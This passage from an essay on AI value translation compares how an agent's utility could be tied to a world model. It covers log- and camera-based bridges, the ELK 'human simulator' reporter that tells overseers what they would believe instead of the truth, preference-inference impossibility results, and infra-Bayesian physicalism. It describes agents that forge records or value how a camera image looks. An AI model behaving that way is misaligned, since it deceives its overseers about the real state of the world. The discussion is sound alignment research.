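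The log is an input memory of the kind Chalmers described, and the bridge is like the maps under which a strip of paper implements an automaton. The bridge follows the old model's rule exactly, because each new entry changes the result. It is also very short, since it only checks whether the number of entries is even. A bridge based on the room itself has to specify which arrangements of particles are a diamond, which could take far more bits.

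The log gives the right answer as long as nobody else touches the diamond. The table compares this bridge with one that reads the room and one that reads only the camera. The diamond starts in the room in every case.

| What happens | Utility by the room | Utility by the log | Utility by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A thief takes the diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent removes the diamond and forges a second log entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
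| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log bridge, the agent values the records rather than the diamond. It has no reason to stop a thief, and it can undo any loss by forging an entry. Limiting the bridge's computing power would not exclude this bridge, because the old model needs only one bit of memory to run. The limit might work better if the old model were as complicated as a person's understanding of the world.

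De Blanc's observation terms exclude the log bridge if the new model includes the theft in the second row, because the log implies a sparkle while the camera shows darkness. But in the last row, the same terms count against the bridge based on the room. The old model has no taped cameras, so it predicts darkness whenever the diamond is missing, whereas the new model predicts a sparkle. The camera bridge matches the observation perfectly. So a criterion that ties states to observations can favour a bridge that makes the agent value how things look, which is what de Blanc wanted to avoid.

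### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a learned version of the camera bridge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted videos look best to people. Some series of actions would lead to a good video because somebody had tampered with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video, so we would like to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

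To have something definite to reason about, they suppose that the predictor and the human each use a network of variables with probabilities for how the variables depend on one another. Two kinds of reporter could then result from the training:

- The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
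- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a human would believe after seeing them.

People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and both reporters answer those cases correctly, so the training answers do not separate the translator from the simulator. They do break the kind of tie that arose with the counter, because a reporter that swapped "yes" and "no" would fail. If people make mistakes in their answers, the simulator fits those answers better than the translator does, because it makes the same mistakes.

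Christiano and colleagues then look for a training penalty that would favor the translator. Several of their ideas resemble the limits on implementation maps, and they find a possible counterexample to each.

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human thinks, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the human model has a fixed size, and the definitions may get longer as the predictor gets more sophisticated. A person takes longer to define in terms of atoms than in terms of solid bodies, and longer still in terms of fields. With a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler. Likewise, in the prime-tester example, the strip of paper had a shorter map than the real computer.

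Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to figure out what is going on, so the translator may only have to look up the result, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video. But looking things up among, say, 10¹³ variables is also slow, and the simulator needs to reason only well enough to answer the training questions. Making those questions harder does not necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer a question that depended on, for example, decoding an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out that cleverly chosen questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

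They also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor calculates late. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has calculated that a robber takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait for the video. But suppose the robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can then answer "yes" before the translator, which has to wait for the robber's decision.

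Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers in different situations. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator will mention the tampering only in that one, and this inconsistency should look suspicious. They suspect that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent, though they think their argument for this is far from conclusive.

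Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can meet this requirement without translating anything, by using the state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations that fit the video. Changing the predictor's state and watching the answers may not reveal whether the reporter is translating, since parasite features pass tests of that kind.

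These are worst-case counterexamples, and none shows that a human simulator would result in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for every case. More recent experiments have tested a narrower problem, in which researchers know what the model is hiding. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. They recovered the word from the model's activations, partly by checking which words its intermediate layers made most likely. This result is encouraging for detecting concealment, but it is less informative about an AI whose concepts have no simple counterpart in ours, because the secret was an ordinary word, such as "dance", that the model could already express.

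### Preferences and planning errors

A related result, from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), concerns inferring what a person wants from what the person does. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R*, which measures how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, the pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person when *p*(*R*) = π.

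Suppose somebody always chooses tea over coffee. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Chooses tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Every reward function fits a person's behavior when paired with some planner, because a planner may ignore the rewards completely. More observations can't help, since the result assumes that we already know what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring pairs with shorter descriptions doesn't solve the problem either.

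1. Let (*p*, *R*) be a pair that fits, perhaps the one that describes the person correctly.
2. Define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then applies *p*. So (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).
3. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair fits as well.
4. A program for one pair becomes a program for the other if we add two minus signs, so their description lengths are nearly the same.

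A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. The contrived pairs in the table do even better on simplicity. A short program can calculate the behaviour π from any pair that fits and build each contrived pair from π, so the contrived pairs are never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

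Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider correct is more complex than these. It has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is an informal conjecture, and the argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it.

The theorem covers only languages that can express operations such as a minus sign briefly, because description length depends on the language. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. A planner that always chooses tea does not use the rewards, so it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the contrived pairs in the table, but probably not mixtures of them that divide the complexity more evenly.

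The reversed pairs closely resemble the two readings of the counter. In both cases, two descriptions fit everything that happens, are almost equally long and assign opposite values. Observations of the world can settle which counter values correspond to a diamond, but the theorem about reversed pairs already allows unlimited observations of behaviour, so more of them would not settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved it, conclude that we have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They think people already share such assumptions, since we often agree about each other's motives.

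We might also look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her brain estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she probably wants the money. If it judges from Bob's manner whether she will win and calls when she expects to lose, she probably wants to please him. But we can tell these two procedures apart only if we know which part of Alice's brain stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. It is also the problem of choosing an implementation map, so looking inside helps only as far as we already have a good map.

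### Attaching value to programs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose doing without a bridge from physics to values, and they raise two objections to such bridges. Kosoy explains the first in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An ordinary learning agent describes the world by what its camera shows, so it can describe every pixel going black very briefly. The agent will therefore take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when somebody throws a towel over the camera. A bridge to valued things creates the same problem. Once the agent's hypothesis includes a way to recognise paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

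The other objection is that somebody could exploit a preference for short bridges. Kosoy and Appel imagine a world whose inhabitants want to influence our agent. The inhabitants could arrange the microscopic states of their world so that a very short bridge is enough to find our agent's valued objects there. The agent might then become convinced that it lives in their world, and act in a way that suits them.

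Kosoy and Appel propose to attach value to the programs that the world runs. The agent then needs a test for which programs those are, which is the question Putnam's rock raises. Their test, called the bridge transform, starts with an agent that is uncertain both about physics and about what various programs output. Roughly, the world counts as running a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different.

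In the simplest case there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probabilities that the agent gives to physical states if the output is 0 and if it is 1. The highest probability that the world is not running the program is

> 1 − *d*(*P*₀, *P*₁),

where *d* is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, suppose an unreliable machine tests whether a certain number is prime and switches on a light. The light comes on with probability 0.9 if the program's answer is "prime" and 0.1 if it is "not prime". Then *d* is 0.8, and there is at most a 20% chance that the program isn't running. A rock on the same table would be in the same condition whichever answer was right, so *d* is 0 and the program need not be running in the rock at all.

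This test seems to deal with the input memory better than most of the restrictions on maps do. A strip that holds the number 9 and two blanks would look the same if 9 were prime, but a computer that had tried to divide 9 by 3 would look different. The test depends on whether the program's result has left any trace, not on whether somebody could calculate the result from what is there.

The test can show that the world must be running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the rock might reveal something that does depend on the answer. In the original version, any program might be running anywhere. Kosoy and Appel's agents prepare for the worst case. To make the theory work, Kosoy and Appel assume the monotonicity principle, that running more programs is never worse, so the worst case is that the world runs only the programs it must. The principle has strange consequences.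 The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding another world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including accepting these consequences, but they don't settle on one.

A post from April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the assumption with a more conservative transform. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which the world runs as few programs as is consistent with the evidence, so the agent can conclude that a program isn't running. The agent can then also prefer that some programs not run. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar step in 2021 but were wary of it. In their version, learning about the world in more detail only narrows the range of programs that might be running, and they expected that losing this property would make learning harder.

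The theory also has its own triviality result. It represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. If the agent has a single distribution instead, as in ordinary probability theory, then more or less every program is always running, according to the discussion published with *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Similarly, if an agent is already certain that 7 × 9 is 63, the theory treats that fact as present in every physical state. So what a rock computes depends on what the agent's beliefs leave undecided. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the answer might still be objective, because an agent's beliefs are themselves part of the physical world and other agents can reason about them, but they leave this to future work.

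For the diamond problem, they suggest choosing a theory of physics in which we can define a diamond and writing a program that simulates that theory. The agent then counts a history containing diamonds as real if the world runs the program on that history. The theory can be out of date, since the world might still run the program for classical physics even if its basic laws are quantum. They consider the choice of theory a matter of definition, and they do not know how to handle theories that involve chance.

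The proposal seems to imply that a detailed computer simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. Many computationalists would welcome the same conclusion about a person's experiences. But for someone who wants a real diamond, the proposal seems to repeat the problem with the log, which is that value is attached to a representation instead of the thing itself. The simulation at least has to do the calculations, whereas a log only has to record the inputs.

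### How far the connection with Putnam goes

The contrived bridge for the broken robot is Putnam's construction with utilities added, but the main works on value translation reached their problems in other ways. De Blanc's paper cites only one work, on a theoretical model of a universal agent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Kosoy and Appel come closest to Putnam's argument when they ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the world runs, but they don't mention Putnam or the replies to him in discussing that question. Nobody seems to have published a theorem that derives a conclusion about utility functions from Putnam's theorem, or proved that the usual restrictions on implementation maps would lead an agent to the right bridge.

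The connection is also looser than it first appears. On the simple mapping account, a rock runs a word processor as soon as a suitable map exists, whereas a bad bridge does harm only if the agent adopts it. What matters for an agent is therefore which bridge its designers' procedure or its training would select. This makes the broken robot's bridge less worrying than the human simulator, because few designers would choose a bridge that needs a new entry every time the clock ticks, but training might well produce a reporter that answers every question as a person would.
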